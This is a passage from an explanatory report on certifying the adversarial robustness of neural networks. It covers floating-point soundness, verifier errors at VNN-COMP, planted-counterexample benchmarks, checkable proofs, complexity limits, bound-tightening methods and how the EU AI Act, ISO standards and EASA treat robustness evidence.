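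An ℓ∞ certificate can also miss attacks that are small in ℓ2 distance. A certificate for 8/255 does not cover an attacker who changes a single pixel value by 9/255, although that moves the image an ℓ2 distance of only 0.035. Converting a certificate to another norm still leaves a smaller guarantee, so Cullen and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that an attacker who can work in a different norm can negate any certificate. But a buyer who doesn't do the conversion may credit the product with several times the protection it has.

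Some changes are large in every norm and still hard to notice. If an image consists of black and white stripes one pixel wide, shifting it by one pixel changes every value by the full 255 steps, yet the picture looks the same. Cullen and colleagues note that certificates for the usual norms are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts like this one. Researchers can verify a model against movement directly, but so far they have done so only for very small movements. Ladner and colleagues describe MetaRoom, a benchmark in which a camera moves through a room. Its budgets are around a hundredth of a millimetre for translation and 0.00025 degrees for rotation.

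A larger certified radius isn't always better. Cullen and colleagues observe that a radius of 2 means little by itself, because there may be many other genuine inputs within that distance or none. If one of them belongs to a different class from the certified input, the certificate guarantees that both get the same label, so the model must mislabel one of them.

### The network on paper and the network that runs

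Even a certificate with the right norm and a realistic budget covers only the network as a mathematical function. Verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits, so carefully built ones round their bounds outwards to keep the exact value inside. Szász and colleagues call this theoretical soundness. Practical soundness requires the bounds to contain the output that the deployed program produces, which has its own rounding errors.

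A computer's result can differ from the exact answer even for a sum of three numbers. The standard 64-bit format can't store 2⁵³ + 1, because above 2⁵³ it holds only every second whole number. A computer that rounds down therefore loses the 1 when it evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right, and returns 0. If it evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 instead, it returns the exact answer, 1. The number of digits also matters. Szász and colleagues show that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

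Suppose a verifier computes the interval for 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right. No step needs rounding, so it returns [1, 1], which is theoretically sound because the exact value is 1. If the deployed program adds the 1 before subtracting 2⁵³, it outputs 0, which is outside the proven interval. If the verifier had used the program's order, it would have rounded outwards after the first step and returned [0, 2], which contains both results.

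A neural network adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the program processes at once. On parallel hardware, the order can change between runs. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds hold for the deployed network if the verifier follows its exact order and precision, but can fail if the deployment may use any order. A verifier could try to guard against the worst order, but simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first don't always find it, and they suspect that finding it is computationally intractable in general. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the result would still describe the network's mathematical formula rather than the deployed program.

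How much rounding matters depends on who built the model. In a network trained in good faith, rounding usually changes only the last digits of a score, so it threatens inputs whose proven margin is close to zero. A margin of 0.2 is large enough to absorb such errors, but a verdict of "safe" doesn't include the margin. If the builder intends to deceive, harmful behaviour in the deployed network can escape verification, as Szász and colleagues showed for all eight verifiers they tested.

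Szász and colleagues describe the conditions that would make a practically sound verifier feasible, though they don't offer one. The deployed program would have to run the same way every time, using an order of operations and a precision that the verifier knows and copies. Alternatively, it could use fixed-point arithmetic, which allows a guaranteed limit on the rounding error. PyRAT, which was not among the eight verifiers, maintains "floating-point soundness", according to its developers. Szász and colleagues nonetheless say they know of no method that stays sound when the order of operations varies at random, despite explicit claims of soundness.

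### Wrong answers from verifiers

Rounding also makes it hard to tell when a verifier is wrong. Kaulen and colleagues report that at VNN-COMP 2025 some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another, which the organisers had not noticed in earlier contests. The organisers therefore scored the results twice. The strict count accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property on the evaluation machine, while the tolerant count also accepted one that missed by up to a millionth. Each figure below combines incorrect answers with missing counterexamples.

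| Tool | Errors, strict count | Errors, tolerant count |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

The rule change raises SobolBox's error rate from about 4% of its answers to 29%. The competition's totals show that all 433 additional errors across the five tools were answers of "safe".

Those answers may have been correct. Suppose the lowest margin within the perturbation budget is half a millionth. The property holds and a verifier can prove it, but if counterexamples are accepted with a tolerance of a millionth, the input with that margin counts as one. Ladner and colleagues explain that such a tolerance changes the problem, so two tools could contradict each other and both be right.

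Under the 2026 rules, the input of a counterexample must now lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run it in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property with no tolerance applied, the counterexample can overturn another tool's "safe" verdict. If the output falls short of a violation by up to 0.0001, the tool that found it still earns full points, but other tools lose none. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run is itself a rounded computation, so the result in a borderline case can still depend on numerical details.

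Under these stricter rules, eight of the 13 tools in 2026 still had errors. Agate, which its developer describes as an early work in progress, had 955. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14, ACT 10 and SobolBox 2, while CORA and the winner, α,β-CROWN, had one each. The test cases changed between the contests, so the rise from 5 to 94 doesn't prove that NeuralSAT got worse. But NeuralSAT's errors do weaken the contrast between sound tools and smoothing, because they amount to about 3.4% of its answers in 2026, far more than the one-in-a-thousand failure probability that Cohen and colleagues allow for each smoothed certificate. α,β-CROWN's single error in more than 3,000 answers is well below that rate.

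### Tests with known answers

The competition can expose a false "safe" result only if someone finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for every case in a benchmark of vision transformers, which process an image as a series of patches. The proofs later turned out to be unsound, but none of the other tools had found a counterexample during the competition.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, get around this by planting the counterexamples themselves. They pick a random point near the edge of the budget, then train the network to mislabel it by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then attack the finished network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 PGD restarts of 5,000 steps each, and drop any case where an attack finds a counterexample. This left 206 planted counterexamples across 26 small networks. Each is a real failure that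 a far heavier attack than usual missed, which supports the warning that a failed search proves little by itself.

Any tool that certifies one of these cases as safe is wrong. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their two modes, each wrongly certified all ten planted failures in two of the networks. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly certified 29 of 30 in three others. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such errors, though neither could process the transformer networks.

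Zhou and colleagues traced the errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to the same piece of code. Both tools compute bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. Its code for average pooling, a step that replaces patches of an image with their averages, treated the distance between neighbouring patches as equal to their width. In these networks the two differed, so the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the connection to an outside optimisation program.

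A second verifier may not catch a false proof if it shares a library with the first. Two tools from different developers produced the same ten false proofs because they ran the same faulty code. An auditor who wants independent confirmation has to check whether the tools share code.

Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, tests for both wrong "safe" and wrong "unsafe" verdicts. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it turns 100 logical formulas into networks. Each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. Part of the network computes the formula, and the rest rejects any input that isn't exactly 0 or 1. A counterexample exists only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. The benchmark's designer knows that 50 of the formulas can be satisfied and 50 can't, so both kinds of error can be detected.

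Passing such tests is limited evidence that a tool is sound. The networks in *SoundnessBench* have inputs of at most 75 values, and Zhou and colleagues chose small ones so that more tools could run them. The pooling bug appeared only because one of their nine designs happened to break the library's assumption. A tool that passes may still have a bug in a type of layer that no benchmark includes.

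### Proofs that another program can check

An alternative to testing the verifier is to require evidence for each answer. A counterexample is enough for "unsafe", but for "safe" the verifier has to write out a proof that a separate program, the proof checker, can verify step by step.

The proof has the same structure as branch and bound. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a tree in which each fork splits a ReLU into "on" and "off". Each leaf is a case that the verifier has ruled out using only linear equations and inequalities. By the Farkas lemma, whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction, such as a negative number that must equal zero. The verifier records the weights. The checker computes the sum, which is far easier than finding the weights, and confirms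 that the forks leave no case out.

The proof for the small model worked by hand has one case split. The model's margin is 0.2 + a − b, where a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(x − 0.5), and the verifier must prove that this margin is positive.

- If the second ReLU is off, b = 0. Since a is never negative, the margin is at least 0.2.
- If the second ReLU is on, b = x − 0.5. Since a is never less than x, the margin is at least 0.2 + x − (x − 0.5) = 0.7.

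The checker only has to add up these few facts, regardless of how the verifier selected the second ReLU for splitting.

Proofs for larger networks can be enormous because the number of cases can double with every ReLU the verifier splits. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), a method that always produced proofs of manageable (polynomial) size would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory, and may well be impossible. Verifiers also make proofs longer by recording every intermediate bound they derive, including those the final argument doesn't use.

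Isac and colleagues remove the unused bounds. Each time the verifier closes a case, their program works backwards from the contradiction to find the bounds it depends on, and deletes the rest. Across several benchmarks, their best version's average reductions ranged from 37% to 82% in proof size and from 30% to 88% in checking time. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time, on top of any time spent producing the proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes to prove the property for a smaller network that stands in for the original, then prove that the substitution is valid. The paper predicts considerably smaller proofs but presents the method as work in progress.

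The checker is also software and can have bugs, but it is much simpler than a verifier. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible, while *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that a checker should meet a higher standard, ideally a proof of its own soundness. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) took a step toward this standard with a checker written in Imandra, a language with a built-in theorem prover. It uses exact arithmetic, so rounding can't affect its verdict, but it runs more slowly than the earlier, unverified checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* reports that this line of work has since produced the first certified checker for neural networks.

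Few buyers could ask for such proofs today. The published system works with one verifier, Marabou, and Zhou and colleagues note that it can't test most others. The competition's organisers called mandatory proofs for "safe" answers a longer-term goal in 2025 and repeated the same wording in 2026. The newer tools that give statistical guarantees don't have such proofs yet, because the proofs would need a formal treatment of probability.

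A checked proof removes the need to trust the verifier, so it protects against errors like the pooling bug. It doesn't account for rounding in the deployed program, because the theorem is still about the network as a mathematical formula.

### What a partial guarantee is worth

Cullen and colleagues respond to two objections to their position. The first is that any certificate improves security, even if the protection is incomplete. They agree, but expect the word "guarantee" to create a false sense of security that draws attention away from other defences. The second is that certificates are for technical users, and researchers aren't responsible for how the public interprets them. They reply that people without the technical background will also rely on these results, and may overestimate them.

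Cullen and colleagues answer the first objection by predicting how people behave, but they offer no measurements of how users respond to certificates. Their prediction also doesn't change what a proof guarantees. If the proof is valid and the deployed program matches it, no attacker can succeed with any change inside the budget, even using an attack that nobody has invented yet. An attacker then has to make a larger change, which may be easier to notice. Cullen and colleagues call the size of the certified region "a reliable proxy" for how detectable an attack is and what it costs, although they say elsewhere in the paper that a certificate does not measure the effort an attack needs.

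The value of a partial guarantee depends on what else the attacker can do. Suppose small pixel changes can make a model fail on 25% of its inputs and rotations on 40%, with 20% vulnerable to both. An attacker who can use either method can make the model fail on 45%. A perfect defence against pixel changes would reduce that only to 40%, because rotation still works on most of the inputs it protects. If the attacker could not rotate the image, perhaps because the camera is fixed and the attack has to pass through a digital channel, the same defence, with an identical certificate, would reduce the failure rate from 25% to zero.

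A partial guarantee can also have a downside, because making a network verifiable can reduce its ordinary accuracy. A buyer who faced the first attacker and insisted on a verifiable network could lose 20 percentage points or more of ordinary accuracy, as the CIFAR-10 networks did at 8/255, to make 5% of inputs safer.

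## Whether the interval can be closed on models in use

The undecided share would be a temporary problem if better verifiers could eliminate it. Verifiers have improved a great deal since the 2019 experiment, in which 22 CPU-years left wide gaps. Complexity theory suggests that no fast method can close the gap for every network, but it is little help in predicting whether the gap can be closed for a particular network, which has to be tested by running verifiers on it.

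### Why exact verification is hard

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but finding one, or showing that none exists, can take far longer. Li and colleagues credit Katz and colleagues (2017) with proving that verification is NP-complete even for ReLU networks. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed solution fast, meaning in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete question is among the hardest of these, because a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every question in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

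One way to show that the problem is hard is to turn a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each with three different variables, such as "A or B or not C". Solving it means deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause.

Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true. The clause above becomes the sum s = A + B + (1 − C), and ReLU(1 − s) is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. To discourage inputs such as 0.5, the network adds a penalty of x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable x, which is the distance from x to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. The margin is the total:

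m = Σ ReLU(1 − s) over all clauses + Σ [x − ReLU(2x − 1)] over all variables.

The attacker may set each input anywhere from 0 to 1. An assignment that satisfies the formula brings the margin down to 0, so the network is not robust. If no assignment satisfies it, the margin is at least 1 for every input. In that case, rounding each input to 0 or 1 makes at least one clause false. Before rounding, that clause's three terms add up to the total distance its three variables move when rounded. The clause therefore adds at least 1 minus that distance to the margin, and the penalties add the distance back.

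The jump from 0 to 1 makes approximation hard as well. A fast method that always came within 0.4 of the exact bound could distinguish the two cases and so solve 3-SAT. Multiplying the network's scores by 1,000 widens the jump to 1,000, so a fast method with an error of up to 400 could also solve it. Unless every problem in NP can be solved quickly, every fast sound verifier must leave arbitrarily wide gaps on some networks.

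The triangle relaxation cannot distinguish satisfiable from unsatisfiable formulas in this construction, because it returns a bound of 0 for all of them. The input to ReLU(2x − 1) lies between −1 and 1, so the upper side of the triangle lets the output be as high as x, which cancels the penalty. Setting every input to 0.5 then makes every clause add up to 1.5, which counts as true.

These are worst-case results. Some networks are too hard for any fast method, but trained networks may not be among them, and even networks built from logic puzzles can be feasible to verify. The SAT ReLU benchmark builds its networks from random logical formulas with up to 100 variables, and so up to about 10³⁰ possible assignments. At VNN-COMP 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 100 cases. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but only 9 of the 50 proofs, so the result depended heavily on the search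 method.

### Ways to tighten the bound

The small model worked by hand earlier has a margin of 0.2 + a − b, where a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(x − 0.5) and x runs from −1 to 1. The exact lower bound on the margin is 0.2. The triangle relaxation gives −0.05 because it allows b to be 0.25 at x = 0, where the true values of a and b are both 0.

Mixed-integer programming (MIP) gives each unstable ReLU a switch d, which must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input z lies between l and u, its output a satisfies

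a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ u·d,  a ≤ z − l·(1 − d).

These constraints force a = z when d = 1 and a = 0 when d = 0. If d could take any value between 0 and 1, they would describe the triangle, so the only extra work is searching over the switches. The small model has two switches and therefore four settings. One is impossible because the second ReLU can't be on while the first is off, and the lowest margin among the other three is 0.2.

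Every extra switch doubles the number of settings. Li and colleagues ran MIP on 100 CIFAR-10 inputs and found that running time grew almost exponentially with the number of switches. Many runs hit the 2,500-second limit, even though the networks were small.

A multi-neuron relaxation bounds several ReLUs together. In the small model, b never exceeds a, because x − 0.5 is always less than x. Adding the constraint b ≤ a to the two triangles proves a margin of at least 0.2 without search. Newer methods use such constraints to get past the limit that the 2019 experiment measured. But a network with 1,000 unstable ReLUs has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples, so a tool has to choose a few groups, and these may not tighten the bound much.

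Cutting planes are constraints that hold for every real input but exclude the false point where the relaxation reaches its minimum. In the small model, b ≤ a is also a cutting plane because it excludes a = 0 with b = 0.25. α,β-CROWN uses two cutting-plane methods, one of which, BICCOS, infers new cuts from its branch-and-bound search.

Optimised linear bounds take less computing, but evidently can't close a wide gap on their own. The α in the tool's name refers to its optimisation of the slope of the line that bounds each ReLU from below. On ten MNIST images at ε = 0.1, Li and colleagues found that this optimisation reduced the bound's average error from 42.7 to 35.5, but took about 50 times as long. At ε = 0.01, it reduced the error by only 1%.

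Branch and bound closes most of the remaining gap, and the β in the tool's name refers to how it uses each split. Suppose the tool splits the first ReLU of the small model and takes the case where that ReLU is off, so a = 0 and x ≤ 0. The triangle for the second ReLU gives a bound of −0.05 − 0.25x. Without the constraint x ≤ 0, the tool would have to allow x = 1 and would return −0.3. To use the constraint, it adds a term β·x with β at least 0. This term is never positive when x ≤ 0, so the bound stays valid. With β = 0.25, the x terms cancel and the bound rises to −0.05.

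*Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, presents a newer addition that uses the split to shrink the ranges themselves. Once x lies between −1 and 0, the input to the second ReLU lies between −1.5 and −0.5, so that ReLU is off and the bound becomes exactly 0.2. The tool's developers say that clipping cut the running time by more than half when they verified neural networks that prove a control system stable.

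These improvements have been large in practice. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang et al., 2021) reports higher verified accuracy than semidefinite relaxations in a thousandth of the time. The semidefinite verifier that needed hours per image on a one-layer network is therefore a poor guide to what certifiers can feasibly compute now.

### Stopping at a chosen gap

Li and colleagues' verifier, E-Globe, computes both bounds in one branch-and-bound search. β-CROWN supplies the lower bound. For the upper bound, E-Globe writes the input of each unstable ReLU as z = p − q, where p and q are at least 0 and their product is 0. Since only one of them can be positive, p equals ReLU(z). This formula has no on/off variables, so a solver for continuous problems can search it directly. The solver may stop at a local minimum, but any point that meets the constraints exactly corresponds to a real input and so gives a valid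 upper bound. In practice the solver lets the product be slightly above 0, so a tester should rerun the network on any counterexample to confirm it.

The search stops as soon as either bound settles the case. It also stops when the two bounds are closer together than a tolerance the user chose, or when it reaches its limit on iterations. (Li and colleagues call the tolerance ε, the usual symbol for the perturbation budget.)

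A loose tolerance can end the search too early. In the small model, the bounds start at −0.05 and 0.2. With a tolerance of 0.3, the search would stop there and leave the input undecided, while with a tolerance of 0.1 it would have to make a split that proves the input safe. If the search reaches its tolerance, the only inputs it can leave undecided are those whose exact margin is within the tolerance of zero. This is more informative than a plain "unknown" because it shows how fragile the undecided inputs could be.

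The table shows the average distance from the exact bound on ten MNIST images.

| Method | Which bound | Error at ε = 0.01 | Error at ε = 0.1 | Time at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | lower | 2.57 | 68.01 | 0.003 s |
| CROWN | lower | 0.472 | 42.73 | 0.002 s |
| α-CROWN | lower | 0.467 | 35.53 | 0.11 s |
| E-Globe | upper | 0.0004 | 0.43 | 1.36 s |

MIP took 161 seconds on average at ε = 0.1, and E-Globe came close to the exact answer in about a hundredth of that time. However, E-Globe's small error is in the upper bound, while a certificate depends on the lower bounds. On these images, the lower bounds had large errors, which accounted for almost all of the gap.

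On 100 CIFAR-10 inputs at ε = 0.03, E-Globe's upper bounds were within 0.003 of the exact answer on average, while PGD's were off by 0.204. The comparison is unfavorable to PGD, which ran for only 0.002 seconds per input. Li and colleagues also say that PGD yields no valid upper bound when it finds no counterexample, but every point PGD visits gives a valid upper bound.

Li and colleagues illustrate the complete method on one difficult CIFAR-10 input, which MIP took more than 2,000 seconds to solve. E-Globe found a nearly exact upper bound early, and the gap then shrank mainly because the lower bound rose over hundreds of rounds of splitting. A looser tolerance made the search much faster. One example can't show how much the method would reduce the share of a test set left undecided.

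The published pseudocode also contains an error that affects soundness. After a split, it sets the overall lower bound to the larger of the two halves' bounds, when it should use the smaller. If one half had a bound of 0.5 and the other −1, it would return 0.5 and declare the input safe, although the second half might contain a counterexample. This is probably a slip in the write-up, but anyone implementing the method from the paper should correct it.

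### What the winning tool left undecided

The organisers of VNN-COMP run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and entrants choose their settings before they see the final test cases. In 2025, a proof found just before the time limit scored the same as one found immediately. The regular track contained the benchmarks that at least half of the entrants voted for, and the extended track contained the rest.

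According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 cases in the regular track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples for 1,082. The benchmark results imply 2,699 cases in total, so α,β-CROWN left 124 undecided, or 4.6%. In the extended track it left 143 of 749 undecided, or 19%. Across both tracks, it left 7.7% undecided.

The regular-track average is misleadingly high because 1,080 of the solved cases came from the safeNLP benchmark, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Three image benchmarks accounted for 123 of the 124 undecided cases, and 21% of the cases in those three were undecided. The next table covers selected benchmarks from both tracks. "Inputs" is the number of values the attacker can vary.

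| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proven safe | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| cGAN (image generation) | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| CORA (digits and small photographs) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 22 | 131 | 27 (15%) |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 137 | 38 | 25 (12.5%) |
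| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 | 29 | 71 (35.5%) |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 125 | 0 | 75 (37.5%) |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | up to 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The number of parameters poorly predicts how hard a network is to verify. The largest network, VGG16, had no undecided cases, while the vision transformers, among the smallest in the table, had the highest share. The number of inputs explains part of this. A verifier can split the input range instead of the ReLUs, but halving the range of every input produces 32 pieces for five inputs and 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-sized image.

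The VGG16 results are harder to interpret because some cases let the attacker change only one pixel, others let every pixel change, and the benchmark's description doesn't give the size of the changes. The 17 proofs show that a verifier can process a network with 138 million parameters, but not that the network is robust at a budget such as 8/255.

A tool can also leave few cases undecided without being able to prove much. On the Collins Aerospace benchmark, which has by far the most inputs, α,β-CROWN settled every case by finding a counterexample. On a benchmark of road-sign networks, it found 43 counterexamples, proved nothing and left two cases undecided.

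The undecided shares also come from filtered sets of test images. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, the designers removed images that a basic version of CROWN could prove safe. For ViT, they also removed images that PGD could break with 1,000 restarts. Both filters make the undecided share larger than it would be on a random sample. On the other hand, the contest includes only networks that someone thought a verifier could handle.

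### The same cases with other tools

On TinyImageNet, α,β-CROWN left 12.5% of cases undecided, compared with 23.5% for NeuralSAT, 48.5% for PyRAT and 97.5% for CORA. Running several tools can help if they solve different cases. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* found that leading verifiers complemented one another strongly, and that the tools in the 2022 contest did too. In the 2025 contest, the winner solved at least as many cases as any other tool on nearly every benchmark, so a second tool may now add less.

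NNV is one apparent exception. The strict scoring credits it with 190 proofs on the 200 CIFAR-100 cases, which would reduce the undecided share to 5%. But α,β-CROWN is credited with 29 counterexamples on the same cases, so at least 19 cases must be counted as both safe and unsafe. The more tolerant scoring marks 19 of NNV's answers as wrong. They probably came from its conformal mode, so a certifier should not count them as proofs.

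The way a developer writes a network can also widen the gap. The ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks to make them harder to verify, replacing stable ReLUs with unstable ones while keeping the function the same. For example, a ReLU whose input z always lies between 1 and 3 simply outputs z, so it can be replaced with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z), which gives the same output but contains two unstable ReLUs. α,β-CROWN left 22% of the benchmark's cases undecided, although these include some of the original networks. Simplifying a network before verification could therefore close some gaps without changing its behaviour.

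Ladner and colleagues summarise the seventh contest, held in Lisbon in July 2026. Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the contest would use much the same procedures as recent ones and accept new benchmarks. When the test cases change from year to year, the number solved can't show whether the undecided share has fallen. A fixed set of cases would make progress measurable, and Kaulen and colleagues list such benchmarks among their ideas for future contests.

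### How far deployed models are from these networks

The vision transformers in the contest have two or three layers, each with three attention heads (units that relate different parts of an image to one another). Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and replaced one standard component with one that is easier to verify. The networks label only about 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The budget is 1/255, an eighth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. ViT-Base, a common, ordinary-sized vision transformer, has 12 layers, 12 heads per layer and about 86 million parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as the contest networks.

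Attention is also harder to relax than a ReLU, because it multiplies values that both depend on the input. Once a verifier knows whether a ReLU is on or off, its bound for that ReLU is exact. For a product of two numbers between 0 and 1, the tightest convex relaxation allows any value from 0 to 0.5 when both numbers are 0.5, although the true product is 0.25. Halving both ranges reduces the largest error to a quarter of its previous size, but no finite number of splits removes it.

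The contest's object detector is also simplified. It is based on YOLOv2, a well-known detector, but has a much smaller core network and takes images of only 52 × 52 pixels. α,β-CROWN left 15% of the detector's cases undecided.

Closing the interval is even further off for language models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 1,200 times as many as VGG16. It turns each token into 12,288 numbers, so its longest input of 2,048 tokens becomes about 25 million numbers. The contest's only language benchmark, safeNLP, checks a small classifier with 30 inputs, and even there 60% of the cases had counterexamples.

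Text is discrete, so a verifier could in principle check every permitted change. If an attacker may replace three tokens in a 100-token prompt, choosing from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 2 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. Checking them all at a million prompts per second would take more than 600,000 years.

### What more computing would close

Better methods have closed some gaps that once looked permanent and that longer runs of the old methods had not closed. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, originally took between seconds and days per case to verify, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. Most of the inputs left undecided for ADV-MLP-A in 2019 also appear to have been provable, and a tighter relaxation proved them a year later.

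The CORA benchmark is a likely candidate for extra time because its designers set short limits to reward speed. For CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ViT, the limit was 100 seconds per case on a machine with one graphics processor. An institution that certifies a single model could allow much more time. Spending a day on each of the 71 undecided CIFAR-100 cases would take 71 machine-days, or about two and a half days on 30 machines.

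How much that would help depends on the search. In the worst case, each further level of splitting doubles the number of pieces. A day is 864 times as long as 100 seconds, which is enough for fewer than ten more levels. A year on 1,000 machines is enough for about 28. Real searches discard many pieces early, so the extra time can help more than this. But if a network has hundreds of unstable ReLUs and its bound is far below zero, even a year on 1,000 machines may change little.

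How the lower bound moves during a run helps distinguish the two cases. If it has risen most of the way to zero when time runs out, a longer run may well finish the proof. If it has barely moved after hundreds of splits, the certifier needs a tighter relaxation or a different network.

Whether the interval can be closed depends heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the same verifier left almost no inputs undecided for De Palma's student network, which was trained for verification, but could not prove any of the tested inputs robust for the teacher network.

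## What evidence a certifier should require

Some inputs will still be undecided when a certifier has to rule on a model, so the certifier needs to settle in advance how to treat them. Existing rules are of little help because the international standard, European law and aviation guidance all call for evidence of robustness but leave the required level to the developer or the assessor.

### What existing rules ask for

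ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), describes how to use formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement) on neural networks. Its introduction states that an analysis can end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, but does not explain how an assessor should count inconclusive results.

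An assessor who checks stability, the extent to which an output stays the same when the inputs change, must state the set of inputs, the range of outputs and the expected property. To check sensitivity, which suits networks that output a quantity, the assessor must also state the thresholds.

The standard lets users compare the stability of two networks if the networks perform the same task and the assessor checks the same objective on the same inputs. These conditions do not mention the verifier, so two reports on Grad-NN at ε = 0.1 could meet all of them and still give 42% and 88%, the results Maleki and Adibi got with the linear and semidefinite verifiers.

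Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Where appropriate, their security measures must address adversarial examples. The article requires the European Commission to encourage work on benchmarks and measurement methods, but it sets no numerical threshold, no maximum gap between approximate and exact bounds, and no rule for undecided cases.

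An amendment has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). For most of the listed uses, the provider assesses its own system, so it would apply any decision rule itself.

CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are drafting prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness and prEN 18282 on cybersecurity to make Article 15 more concrete. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the part of the Act that the standard covers, but only once the Commission has published a reference to it, so drafts do not qualify. It also seems unlikely that one standard could set a single budget or minimum share for uses as different as recruitment and power grids.

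A third body, ETSI, has already released EN 304 223, a cybersecurity standard for AI. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026) describes it as a baseline of 13 principles and requirements that run from secure design to end of life. The article doesn't mention a robustness threshold.

### Aviation

Aviation guidance is more detailed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) summarises what EASA expects, including evidence that a model is stable and robust across its entire operational design domain (the conditions its developer designed it for). Applicants choose their own performance metrics and show that the model meets them.

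EASA also uses "robustness" broadly. In *MLEAP*, a research project for the agency, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues say it covers unusual inputs and inputs unlike the training data as well as adversarial ones, while other documents, such as the ISO/IEC standards, can use the word differently. A proof for small pixel changes would therefore be only part of what EASA expects. The project worked with numerical performance targets, such as a word error rate of 10% for transcribing air traffic control and 95% accuracy for detecting damage to aircraft, but a system could meet these without withstanding any attack.

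The AI Act applies to aviation through EASA's own rules. EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the chapter of the Act that contains Article 15. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward requirements for particular domains.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* gives a practical example of formal evidence. The agency and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace analysed a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings, for use in ground maintenance. They found that formal methods can support several of EASA's certification objectives, including stability and robustness, but that the tools need to scale better. The report recommends no particular method or tool.

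The same use case appears in the verification competition. Ladner and colleagues describe robustness checks in which between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%. Because the network outputs a number rather than a label, the certifier has to set a tolerance for how far the estimate may move. Suppose the tolerance is 10 hours and the true worst-case change is 8 hours. The network is then safe by a margin of 2 hours, but a verifier that can prove only a bound of 11 hours cannot confirm this.

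The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when the two bodies were aiming to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and use cases are due in mid-2027.

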